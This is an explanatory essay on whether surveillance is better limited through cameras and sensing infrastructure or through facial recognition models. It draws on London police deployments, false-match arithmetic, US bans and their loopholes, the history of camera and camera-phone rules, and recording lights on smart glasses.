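# Regulating sensing infrastructure versus AI models: lessons from cameras and facial recognition

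## How a camera picture becomes a decision about a person

Facial recognition is software that compares pictures of faces to establish who someone is. Phones use it to recognise their owners, border agencies to check travellers and police forces to look for suspects. It is the best-known form of AI surveillance, which means watching people or places with sensors and using software to interpret what they record. Such a system has four parts: a sensor that captures a signal, data to compare it with, a model (the trained software) that turns the signal into a result, and somebody who acts on that result.

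Lawmakers have written rules on the placement of cameras, the storage of face data, the purchase of recognition software, and what an officer may do after a match. Cameras and their networks are physical and visible, while a model is a file that a vendor can replace overnight, so a rule on one may work differently from a rule on the other. London is a convenient place to see how these parts fit together, because its main police force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), publishes a log of its street deployments of facial recognition.

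### From the street to the stop

The Met uses live facial recognition, in which software checks each face in a camera feed against a list as people walk by. Some of the cameras are mounted on police vans. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police put cameras on lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to make the stops. More than 470,000 people passed those cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

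Suppose a woman walks past one of these cameras. The camera records video, but the software can use her face only while she is in what police call the zone of recognition. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a glossary from the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines this zone as the space in which imaging conditions are good enough for the software. The zone is smaller than the camera's field of view. Glare, dim light, a hat or a downward glance can spoil the picture.

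The software locates a person's face in the video frame, and the model converts it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face's features. Templates are specific to the algorithm that made them, so a police force that changes its algorithm has to generate new ones from the original photographs. A force that deletes its templates but keeps the photographs can rebuild the whole set in the same way.

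The software then compares the woman's template with a stored set of templates, called the gallery, or the watchlist when it holds people the police are looking for. A live deployment normally uses a small selection from a much larger police image collection. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance, forces should choose that selection for a specific operation or policing objective. The model computes a similarity score for each entry. If the woman's best score is below a threshold, the system generates no alert, and the Met says it deletes her biometric data immediately. If the score is above the threshold, the system generates an alert with the matching watchlist picture.

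An officer then looks at both images, takes account of things like light and headwear, and decides whether to approach her. The College calls this adjudication. No one speaks to her until this is done, and the conversation may end in an arrest, some other measure or no action.

The human check does not always work. In February 2024 the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in central London. The software had mistaken him for his brother, who was on the watchlist, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. South East Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them several identity documents. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, challenged the Met's policy in court. In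 April 2026 the judges, Holgate and Farbey, upheld the policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. A better model might have told the brothers apart, but the officers were responsible for holding Thompson after he showed them his documents.

### Four layers and the people who control them

Each step in this chain belongs to a layer, meaning a part of a surveillance system that a rule can target.

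The sensor layer consists of devices that turn something physical into a recorded signal, which here means cameras but can also include microphones and Wi-Fi receivers. Sensors become sensing infrastructure when they are installed as a network, with mounts, connections, storage and contracts. The Met runs its own recognition cameras, but in many cities the owner is the council, a shop or a landlord. According to *Facial Recognition AI* (Hu, 2025), New York's police network joins more than 18,000 public and private cameras, and officers can watch the footage live or review it later.

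The data layer holds the photographs and templates. Whoever keeps the database controls this layer, and a different body may do the searching. The Police National Database, for example, serves forces across the UK. In a live deployment, a senior officer, usually a superintendent or above, authorises the operation and should approve the watchlist criteria.

Vendors such as NEC, Corsight and Cognitec control most of the model layer, since they train the software and decide when to update it. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, noted in its test of Cognitec's software that the Police National Database uses it. The data and the model in that system therefore come from different organisations, and a rule addressed to one organisation would not automatically bind the other.

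Deployment is a particular body's use of the system for a particular purpose. In the London case, the police choose the street, the hours, the reason and the officers who check alerts.

Real products do not always follow these divisions. The vendor writes the matching software, but the customer sets the threshold. A template is stored data, but it is useless without the model that produced it. Some cameras, including ones in New Orleans, have facial recognition built in, so one purchase includes both the sensor and the model.

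### Verification, identification and the timing of a search

When a phone unlocks, its software compares one face with one stored template to check whether this is the expected person. This is verification. Identification is a search through a whole gallery to find out who an unknown person is. The woman on the London street went through identification, possibly without noticing.

The same model can often do both jobs, but the errors add up differently. Most search algorithms simply run one comparison for every entry in the gallery, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains (NIST is the US standards institute). Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that a single comparison wrongly links two different people, and let N be the size of the gallery. The chance that a person who is not in the gallery sets off a false alert is then

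1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when the result is small.

At one false match per million comparisons, a stranger who tries to unlock a phone has a one in a million chance of being falsely matched. If the same stranger is searched against a gallery of 1,000 people, the chance rises to about one in 1,000, and against a million people it is about 63%. A sizeable minority of algorithms work differently, and some of those hold the false alert rate steady however large the gallery grows.

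This difference is one reason to regulate identification more strictly. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, has asked whether the law should treat identification and verification differently, and what could go wrong if it regulated verification lightly. One risk comes from central storage. A phone needs only its owner's template, but an identity scheme that keeps everybody's template in a central database for verification also holds a gallery that someone could later search to identify people.

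Identification can also happen live or after the event. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a still picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera, with a reference database. Leicestershire Police used retrospective search but not live recognition when the UK data protection regulator (ICO) audited it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The Met also lists a third use, in which an officer photographs a particular person and runs a search on the picture.

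Live recognition scans everyone who passes, usually against a short list, and gives officers little time to decide. A retrospective search looks for only the person in the picture but may compare that face with a far larger gallery. The output also differs. In his slides, Grother, of NIST, contrasted searches that return only scores above a threshold with investigative searches, which set the threshold at zero and return a ranked list for a human to review. Investigative searches produce candidates even if the right person is not in the gallery, and the known wrongful arrests in the United States came from such searches.

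Footage can also be useful when facial recognition fails. After a gunman killed a health insurance executive in Manhattan in December 2024, cameras recorded the suspect at several places in the city, but a hood and mask made it hard for facial recognition to identify him. Police published a picture from a hostel where he had lowered the mask, and a customer at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania recognised him. Hu counts this as a failure of facial recognition but grants that the camera network mattered to the investigation. A ban on facial recognition models would not have changed that network.

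### What one false match in a million means on a busy street

This illustrative example uses round numbers and does not describe any real system. Cameras capture 50,000 faces a day, and software compares each with a watchlist of 1,000 people, which makes 50 million comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, the police get 50 false alerts a day. If ten people on the watchlist also walk past and the system finds nine of them, officers receive 59 alerts, of which nine, or about 15%, are correct. Most alerts are wrong despite the low false match rate because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist.

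Changing one layer at a time gives different results.

| Change | Layer | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Cameras capture half the faces | Sensors | 25 | 4 or 5 | 15% |
| Watchlist of 100, still including the ten | Data | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Model makes a tenth of the false matches | Model | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| An officer must check every alert | Deployment | 50 | 9 | 15% |

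Using fewer cameras reduces correct and false alerts in the same proportion, so the share of alerts that are correct stays the same. But it is the only change in the table that reduces the number of people scanned, with 25,000 fewer scanned each day.

The shorter watchlist helps only if the police keep the people who are likely to walk past the camera. The table's figures depend on the ten people who walk past being among the 100 who stay on the list. If the police cut names at random, about one of the ten would remain, and the share of correct alerts would fall back to 15%.

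The better model gives the same figures as the shorter list, but a force that gets a model ten times better can expand its watchlist from 1,000 to 10,000 and end up with 50 false alerts a day again. Police watchlists are long. Older versions of NEC's software produced about one false alert per 1,000 faces in tests with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, Computer Weekly reported, whereas the Met's lists in 2026 have mostly held 17,000 to 19,000.

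An officer's check can keep a false alert from leading to a stop, but it doesn't reduce the number of false alerts. The best available figure comes from the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. In the year to September 2025, the Met's system falsely flagged ten people. Police did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If officers in the example did equally well, they would make 30 wrongful stops a day instead of 50. Ten cases are far too few to establish a rate, though, and the officers who stopped Thompson were also supposed to be a safeguard.

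Current systems make far fewer false matches than one in a million. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a deployment at Oxford Circus on 23 July that was close in size to the example, with an estimated 50,465 faces and a watchlist of 18,100. The example's error rate would have produced more than 900 false alerts there. Police recorded 12 alerts, none of them as false, and four arrests. They recorded no action in seven cases, so even a correct alert often leads to no action.

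Those are the police's own records, which can include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. An independent test supports the same conclusion. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers who had walked through the crowd at five real deployments in 2022, and compared it with a list of some 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of the volunteers when their pictures were on the list. The researchers estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000, and one per 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. That is roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons, a hundredth of the rate in the example, although the estimate is based on only seven false alerts.

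By choosing the threshold, the police partly decide how often a vendor's model is wrong and about whom. When the researchers lowered it to 45, the software found 94% of the volunteers, but the estimated false alert rate with the 18,000 list rose to one per 830 people. At 63 there were no false alerts, but the software found only 83% of the volunteers. A lower threshold also made the errors more uneven across groups. At 50, with the full list, the false alert rate was 0.52% for all volunteers, 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. At 55 the researchers found no statistically significant difference between groups, but with only seven alerts, a difference would have been hard to detect. Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged were Black, which the force attributes to the small sample.

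Even an accurate system may have nobody to find. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

Both supporters and opponents of live facial recognition have a case. In one year, the Met made 962 arrests after live deployments and counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Supporters can fairly ask whether any other police tactic bothers so few people by mistake. Big Brother Watch objects to the scanning itself, and even a model that made no errors would not resolve its objection, which concerns the cameras and the decision to switch them on.

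Anyone who writes a rule has to choose which of these layers to limit, knowing that the others can change afterwards. A police force can lengthen its watchlist, a vendor can release a new model, and a city can install more cameras or buy access to someone else's. This raises the question of which layer a limit would last at.

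## What makes a rule durable

A rule is durable if it goes on limiting a capability for years, despite attempts to repeal or evade it and changes in the technology. A strict rule is not necessarily durable. In 2019 California barred police from using biometric surveillance, software that recognises people by bodily features, with officers' body cameras, but the ban ran for only three years. Phil Ting, the assemblyman who co-sponsored it, said in Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* that some of his colleagues were interested in the technology and he could not get a longer term, so a milder rule might have lasted longer.

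Initial compliance with a rule is weak evidence that it will last. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition pre-emptively, after a councillor saw it spreading among other municipalities. A ban like that is easy to obey at first because officers lose nothing they rely on. It becomes harder to obey when a vendor offers a cheap licence or an investigation stalls.

A rule can also stay in force after it stops being useful. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021), a study of how law responds to new technology, gives the example of regulations that require buildings to have or accommodate an operator in each elevator. These rules protected passengers when elevators needed manual control, and some are still in force.

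### Four tests

A rule's durability depends partly on whether it withstands attempts to repeal or amend it, whether it still binds when the technology changes, whether anyone can detect a breach, and whether someone is able and willing to enforce it.

American limits on facial recognition have a poor record of lasting. An attempt to renew California's moratorium failed by two votes. New Orleans let a two-year ban expire in 2022, when its mayor and police leaders argued that the technology would help against rising violent crime. Virginia replaced its 2021 restrictions within a year. A constitutional rule is much harder to remove than a statute, while a president can undo an executive order alone. But Crootof and Ard warn against assuming that the hardest rule to change is the best one. Opponents bargain harder over such a rule before it passes, and legislators struggle to update it afterward,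 so protecting it from repeal can make it obsolete sooner.

Technical change can make a rule ineffective even if nobody repeals it. Much of American gun regulation depends on controlling or recording sales, so it does not reach someone who prints a gun at home.

Breaches are harder to see at some layers than at others. A search with facial recognition software may leave only a log entry. In Norfolk, Virginia, police used the software without the knowledge of the mayor or most of the city council. Breaches are even harder to trace when another agency runs the search. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI published photographs of rioters and asked for help in naming them. The Markup (2021), in an examination of 17 facial recognition bans, reported that Miami's police assigned two detectives to run the faces through the department's Clearview app. An officer in a city with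 a ban who receives a name this way may not know that software produced it.

Detecting breaches is not enough unless someone is willing and able to act on them. The Washington Post revealed in 2025 that New Orleans police were using live facial recognition, and city officials claimed to have paused the programme. Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes the technology, reported in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the programme was still running in April 2026. The city had earlier considered requiring police to get a judge's approval for each use, but the judges rejected the idea because they did not understand the technology well enough.

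### What it costs to get round a rule

Identifying a stranger in the street takes one item from each of the four layers. Suppose a rule forbids the item that a police force uses at one layer. The force then looks for substitution, which means reaching the same result by something the rule does not cover. If it finds several options, it will choose the cheapest. The rule has therefore cost the force

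extra cost = price of the cheapest uncovered substitute − price of the forbidden item.

When a rule restricts a tool, the substitutes may be more expensive or slower, or give poorer results. A police force gives up the capability only if these added drawbacks outweigh the net benefit it got from the capability before the rule. If the rule leaves no substitute, the force loses the capability however much it values it.

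A police force can also break the rule, which limits how much the rule can constrain it. The deterrent is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Where nobody can see a breach or nobody will punish one, the deterrent is close to zero, and even a rule that covers every substitute constrains the force very little.

The following figures are invented. Identifying people is worth $400,000 a year more to a police force than the force spends on it, and legislators are considering a rule on the force's cameras, gallery or model. The last column gives the extra cost after local shops start sharing their camera feeds with the police for a small fee.

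| What the rule forbids | Cheapest substitute it leaves open | Extra cost a year | Extra cost once shops share feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's camera network | Cameras on private land | $900,000 | $60,000 |
| The police photo gallery | A licence to search a company's gallery | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| The vendor's model | A rival vendor's model | $25,000 | $25,000 |

At the start, only the camera rule ends identification. The force would pay to get round either of the other two rules, or both together for $175,000. When the shops' feeds become available, the camera rule falls from the strongest of the three to the second strongest, though its text is unchanged. The force now pays $235,000 to get round all three rules and keeps its capability. Legislators could still end identification by extending the gallery rule to every gallery, whoever owns it, because the force would then have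 nothing to search.

A camera network's size and expense make a camera rule strong only while the police have no cheaper way to get pictures. How broadly a rule applies matters as much as whether it regulates cameras or AI models.

The hypothetical price of a replacement model is close to a real one. In 2025 Milwaukee's police department was considering giving a company 2.5 million photographs in return for search licences worth $24,000, according to The Marshall Project (2025), citing the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel. That values each photograph at just under a cent. Because the department already had the photographs, the deal would have cost its budget nothing.

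Police can get around a rule even more cheaply by asking another agency to run the search. Virginia's 2021 law stopped local police from using facial recognition directly, but a loophole let the state police use it on their behalf. A partner agency has its own gallery and model, so a single request replaces both layers. In the example, if a neighbouring force ran the search for free, the gallery rule and the model rule would add almost nothing to the police's costs.

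The layers are not quite as independent as the example implies. Templates are tied to one algorithm, so a force that had deleted its original photographs would pay far more than the licence fee to change its model.

### Naming the technology or naming the conduct

A rule's wording determines many of the substitutes it leaves open. A technology-specific rule names the technology it covers, while a technology-neutral rule names the conduct or harm. Crootof and Ard treat these as ends of a scale. In their example, a city could prohibit using an AK-47 in a park, or using any gun, or using any weapon, or doing anything that might hurt others. Each version closes off more substitutes than the one before but is less clear about what it forbids.

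Lawmakers have usually preferred technology-neutral laws. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, Paul Ohm (2010) gives their reasons before arguing against them: similar technologies deserve similar treatment, technology changes faster than legislatures can act, and legislators lack the expertise to regulate particular devices. His main example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which restricted tapping a cable much more than intercepting a satellite signal. In the 2000s, intelligence officials told Congress that calls had moved from satellites to fibre-optic cables, so the old distinction now protected foreigners overseas. Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets in 2008.

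Technology-neutral rules also keep working when the people under investigation switch technologies. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has defended the third-party doctrine, under which Americans lose constitutional protection for information they hand to others, partly on this ground. He argues that a neutral rule keeps criminals from using new technology to upset the balance between privacy and security, according to a summary the Cato Institute published with a rebuttal. Ashley Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that opposes most bans, told Governing that she favours general rules for police technology, covering what data police may collect and how long they may keep it, set before any particular device arrives.

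Ohm accepts that technology-neutral laws last longer, but he objects that they shift decisions about surveillance from elected legislators to the executive branch, which he thinks has too often abused surveillance powers when left unchecked. For example, a 1994 statute required telecommunications carriers to make their networks easy to wiretap. Congress passed it after hearings that dealt mostly with digital telephone switches. Its wording was neutral, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and internet calls, which Congress had barely discussed.

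Ohm prefers laws with what he calls a technology sunset, meaning they expire when the facts have changed enough to deserve a new debate. His best example is the Pen Register Act of 1986, which regulated the recording of "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. It covered cordless and mobile phones without a new vote, but it did not plausibly cover internet addresses, so the Justice Department had to ask Congress for new wording. Congress refused the first few times and agreed in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

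Ohm suggests wording such a law one or two steps more generally than the name of the product it targets. In 2002 Congress ordered reports on an FBI internet surveillance tool by its product name, DCS 1000, which he considers a mistake. He suggests a term such as "packet-capture device" instead. By the same method he would write "whole-body scanners", which covers more than one manufacturer's model but less than "radiation scanners".

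Ohm relies on two protections to limit surveillance when a specific law no longer applies. One is the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, whose vagueness makes government lawyers cautious. The other is companies' fear of lawsuits if they help the government too readily. Both protections look weak for facial recognition. When California's moratorium ended, Ting said the state had no safeguards at all for using the technology with body cameras.

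The Pen Register Act also differs from a ban in who has a reason to seek changes. The Justice Department went back to Congress because it wanted clear authority for internet surveillance. A police force that finds a tool outside the wording of a ban can already use it, so those who object must notice the gap, organise and win a vote. Crootof and Ard make the general point that a permissive starting position puts the burden of changing the law on those a technology harms, while a precautionary one puts it on those who profit.

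Crootof and Ard favor neither technology-specific nor technology-neutral rules. Specific rules are clear and keep decisions with the legislature, but they leave gaps and encourage people to design around them. Neutral rules cover more and let legislators agree on an aim while they still disagree about details, but they leave the difficult choices to whoever interprets them, including police forces and companies. Neutral wording can also conceal an old assumption. For example, a rule that truck drivers must stop to rest mentions no particular kind of truck, but it makes little sense for a truck that drives itself.

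Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, questions an idea that both camps often share, that some technologies are so new in their essential qualities that they force the law to change. She argues that the same invention would then have roughly the same legal consequences everywhere, and it does not. In 1973, Sweden required official permission before anyone put records into machine-readable form, while American politicians were more inclined to see computers as a cure for bias and waste. Video surveillance flourished in Britain in the 1990s, but a 1983 constitutional ruling on the census hindered its spread in Germany. The United States allowed a patent on a genetically engineered mouse, while Canada refused one under almost identical statutory language.

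These comparisons are good evidence that a device's features do not determine the law about it. They are weaker evidence about durability, because they show that countries chose differently but give little evidence of which choices lasted. Jones's argument does expose a problem in Ohm's advice to treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently, since someone has to decide which differences matter. The substitution argument offers one practical answer: if police can easily swap one tool for another and get the same result, a rule that separates the two will do little to limit them.

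### Following a person by gait and clothing

A ban on "facial recognition" may or may not apply to software that follows a woman from camera to camera by her walk and her coat.

San Francisco's ban on city departments using face recognition technology almost certainly does not cover software that never examines a face. The San Francisco Administrative Code defines the technology as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes one product that avoids using faces, Veritone's Track, which follows people by attributes such as body size, hair and clothing. When the City of Berkeley (2019) considered its own ban, the proposal quoted San Francisco's definition, so a gap in one city's wording can spread to others.

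A ban on "biometric" identification would do better but would still leave gaps. It would cover identifying people by their walk, which is a bodily characteristic, but not by their coat. Body size is a grey area, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, because biometrics are generally permanent and a person's shape can change.

A fully technology-neutral rule might cover any software that follows an individual through video, including by gait or clothing. It would also cover a search for a lost child in a red jacket, so a city would soon have to write exceptions or ignore its own rule.

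Tracking people by their clothing is an imperfect substitute for facial recognition, which counts in favour of the narrow ban. People take off their coats, and a trail of camera sightings doesn't by itself give police a name. Police still need a face to search a gallery for an unknown person. But if the trail ends at a front door or a parked car, officers can learn the name by ordinary means, and a coat may be all they need to trace someone's movements over an afternoon.

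Under Ohm's method, a city would probably write "face recognition" into its rule and accept that the rule won't cover gait software, expecting the council to debate that software when it arrives. San Francisco has a way to make that debate happen. The chapter of its code that contains the ban also requires departments to submit a policy for each surveillance technology to the Board of Supervisors, which approves policies by ordinance. This duty can cover tools that the ban misses, and it makes the department that wants a tool responsible for returning to the legislature. The duty was still in use almost seven years after the city adopted it. The Board approved changes to the airport's licence plate reader policy in February 2026, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Airport* (2026) policy document. But the chapter also lets other parts of the code exempt police use of public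 safety cameras and drones, so amendments can weaken the approval duty where a tool for following people through video would be most useful.

### When a lasting rule is a mistake

Durability is good only if the rule is good, because legislators often act early, on poor information, and a durable law preserves their errors along with their insights. Scott Surovell, the state senator who sponsored Virginia's 2022 law, compares the unease about facial recognition with what he suspects people felt when police first used radar to measure the speed of cars. He also argues that many mistaken arrests involved older software and errors by officers. Better software removes the reason for a ban that rests only on the software making too many mistakes, but not for one that rests on an objection to the scanning itself.

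The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Ohm cites the legal scholar Jacob Gersen, who explains that sunsets offset gaps in legislators' information, reduce the harm from errors and correct for biased judgement. But the right date is hard to choose. Ohm points out that if the Pen Register Act had expired every four years, Congress would have had almost nothing to discuss in 1990. With a ten-year term, Congress would have considered the internet too early in 1996 and too late in 2006.

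With a sunset, a limit also ends if the legislature does nothing, so the people who want it must act again to keep it. California's moratorium lapsed because its supporters were two votes short, and nobody had to prove it mistaken. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that favours bans, expects police use to expand once any access begins. He cites DNA collection, which started with people convicted of the worst crimes and now extends to some people arrested for misdemeanours.

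Periodic review avoids that default because the rule stays in force while officials examine it. Virginia chose this approach in 2022, planning to study the effectiveness and any discriminatory effects of police use and to re-examine the law in 2025. But its rule already permitted police use with safeguards, so both the permission and the safeguards stayed in force during the wait.

American copyright law has a stronger way to make a limit last. It keeps a general ban on breaking digital locks and considers exemptions every three years. Crootof and Ard count fourteen classes of works that this procedure has exempted, and note that many scholars think it serves the public badly. A similar rule for facial recognition would keep a ban in place and make police argue for each permitted use again every three years.

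## Rules on cameras that people carry

Portable cameras offer the longest record of whether a rule about a sensor can last. George Eastman released the first Kodak in 1888, loaded with flexible roll film. When the roll was full, the owner mailed the camera to Eastman's factory, where staff developed the pictures and put in a new roll. Before the Kodak, photography had taken professional skill, and people generally knew when someone was taking their picture.

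According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*, Kodak had sold 1.2 million cameras by 1905, and nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography. These figures are hard to reconcile, because in a country of about 84 million people they imply more than 20 photographers for every Kodak sold. Photography certainly spread fast, though, and falling prices helped. The first Kodak cost $25, and in 1900 Eastman began selling a simple model, the Brownie, for a dollar.

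### From the Kodak to the flour advertisement

People who ran particular places were the first to restrict portable cameras. Popular histories of photography mention a ban on Kodaks at the Washington Monument and a notice at a seaside resort forbidding guests to use them on the beach. Enforcing such a ban takes only an attendant who can spot a camera, but the ban has no effect outside that place.

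The Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a broader protection in *The Right to Privacy*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 1890. They argued that contract law partly protected people while photographers needed them to sit for a portrait, because a court could infer a promise not to sell the picture. Once a stranger could take a picture in secret, there was no agreement to enforce. Warren and Brandeis therefore wanted courts to recognise a right that held against strangers too. Their main remedy was a lawsuit over publication, and they proposed no limit on cameras.

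New York's highest court ruled in 1902 that state law contained no right to privacy. The plaintiff, Abigail Roberson, was a 17-year-old orphan from Rochester who had sat for a studio portrait and later found her face on a flour advertisement at a neighbour's house. The flour company and its printer had used the picture in 25,000 advertisements. She sued for $15,000 and won at first, as Gandhi (2026) recounts in *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights*. On appeal, Chief Judge Alton Parker ruled against her. Libel law did not help her either, because the picture was flattering. Parker suggested that other women might take it as a compliment.

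After a public outcry, the state legislature passed a statute at its next session, in 1903, that made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. It did not restrict taking the picture. When Parker ran for president in 1904, he complained about photographers taking his picture at home. Roberson replied in an open letter: "I take this opportunity to remind you that you have no such right." The new statute would not have helped him unless someone had used his picture for advertising or trade.

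The statute is still in force as sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. It does well on the tests of durability. An advertiser has to publish the picture, so breaches are easy to see, and the person pictured has a reason to enforce the rule. The wording covers pictures of any kind, so it still applied after photographers gave up roll film. But the statute lasted partly because it limited only one profitable use of photographs and left people as exposed to cameras as before.

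No American legislature seriously tried to restrict ownership of Kodaks, so the American record does not show whether the camera's popularity made such a rule impossible. Millions of amateurs would have been a difficult group to vote against. Legislatures may also have had less reason to restrict the camera, because the best-known complaints were about companies that used portraits, and those companies could have bought pictures from studios even if nobody had owned a Kodak.

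### Camera phones

Saudi Arabia banned the sale of camera phones in the early 2000s but dropped the ban in December 2004, by which time many people already had them. To work, the ban had to stop every buyer and every traveller who might bring a phone into the country.

Japan and South Korea regulated the design instead. Japanese phone companies, which introduced built-in cameras around 2000, agreed among themselves that their phones would make a shutter sound that users could not turn off. Japan never wrote this into a statute. South Korea's telecommunications standards body adopted a similar standard in 2004, setting the sound at 60 to 68 decibels. In the United States, a 2009 bill to require an audible tone never came to a vote.

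As cameras spread, a design standard does not weaken in the way a ban aimed at owners does, because a few manufacturers make most phones and each new sale adds another phone that complies. The Asian shutter-sound standards lasted for two decades, but it is less clear how far they limited secret filming, since people could install a silent camera app or buy a phone abroad. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that illegal filming cases among South Korean sex-crime prosecutions rose from 585 in 2008 to 6,615 in 2017. More phones, more hidden cameras of other kinds and more willingness to report would all increase that number, so the rise does not prove that the sound was useless, but it does show that the sound was not enough to stop secret filming.

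Japan's parliament created a national offence of covert sexual photography in 2023. Until then, prosecutors had relied mostly on local nuisance ordinances. The United States passed a federal voyeurism statute in 2004, which applies on federal property and forbids using any means of recording to capture an image of a person's private areas without consent.

Rules on conduct have gaps too. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state's voyeurism law did not cover a man accused of photographing up women's skirts on a Boston trolley, because the women were not nude or partly nude. Legislators passed an amendment the next day, and the governor signed it the day after. They could act that fast because no organized group defends voyeurism, whereas police forces and vendors defend the gaps in facial recognition bans.

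### Protection that shrinks as devices spread

The spread of a device can also weaken a constitutional protection without any vote. In 1992 federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home parked across the street and pointed a thermal imager, which detects heat, at the building. One wall and part of the roof were unusually warm, which suggested there were grow lamps inside. A judge issued a warrant partly on that evidence, and agents found more than 100 plants.

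In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search and needed a warrant. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's test, surveillance is a search if the government uses "a device that is not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could not otherwise have known without physically entering.

The second part is a problem because it gives police more freedom as a device becomes more common. The court had reasoned similarly in 1986, when it allowed police to look into a fenced garden from an aeroplane without a warrant, partly because flights overhead were routine. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the thermal camera case, called this perverse, since the threat to privacy grows as more people get the equipment. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now sell for a few hundred dollars.

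The general public use test has some merit. If any neighbour can see a warm wall with a cheap gadget, it is odd to forbid only the police to look. Scalia also wrote that general public use may be a factor, so a court could still protect the home after thermal cameras become common. The Supreme Court has never said how many sales would put a device in general public use.

This works much like Ohm's technology sunset, except that a lapse under *Kyllo* would give police more power and no reason to ask the legislature for a debate. *Kyllo* also binds only the government, so it gives people no claim against a stranger with a camera.

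### Smart glasses and the recording light

Smart glasses are glasses with a built-in camera, microphones and software. Meta's, sold under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, are by far the most popular, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Wearers use them for calls, translation and filming, and blind people can ask the software to identify objects in front of them.

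Some men use smart glasses to film women secretly. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) describes criminal cases in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States. More than 70 people who bought Meta's glasses or appeared in recordings have sued the company over intimate and sensitive images, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026).

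The main safeguard on Meta's glasses is a small white light that blinks when they take a picture or record video. It does the same job as the shutter sound, and users have also tried to defeat it. The glasses already disabled the camera when something covered the light. In July 2026 Meta announced an update to the second-generation model that shuts off the camera if someone has damaged the light, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. An August update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through, according to Outlook Business. People can still buy black-market accessories that block the light without triggering the detector.

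Even an intact light helps only people who know what it means. HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against the glasses, found that 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal. In the same survey, 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). HateAid has an interest in the result, but both findings are plausible because the light is tiny and Meta designed the glasses to look ordinary.

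Meta could also change its policy on the light. Constantin (2026) reported in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* that the company was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would keep the light off.

### NameTag

Facial recognition software can turn camera glasses from a device that records people into one that also identifies them. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta's phone app for its smart glasses contained facial recognition code known as NameTag. The app was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

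Researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) examined the app and confirmed the finding. Once active, the software would convert each new face in view into a template of 2,048 numbers and compare it with the templates in the wearer's database. Meta had not made the feature available to customers, but another researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the database by hand, and found that the glasses detected that face when it came into view.

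Meta's engineers reportedly considered two versions of facial recognition for its smart glasses. One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, while the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service like Instagram, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). Both could use the same sensor and model and differ only in the gallery of faces they search.

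The number of false matches would depend heavily on the size of the gallery. Suppose the software makes one false match per 100 million comparisons, roughly the rate implied by the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight. With a gallery of 500 friends, about one stranger in 200,000 would get a wrong name. With 500 million public accounts, an invented figure, each stranger would produce five false matches on average. Even the friends-only version would have to compute a template for every stranger to check whether they were a friend.

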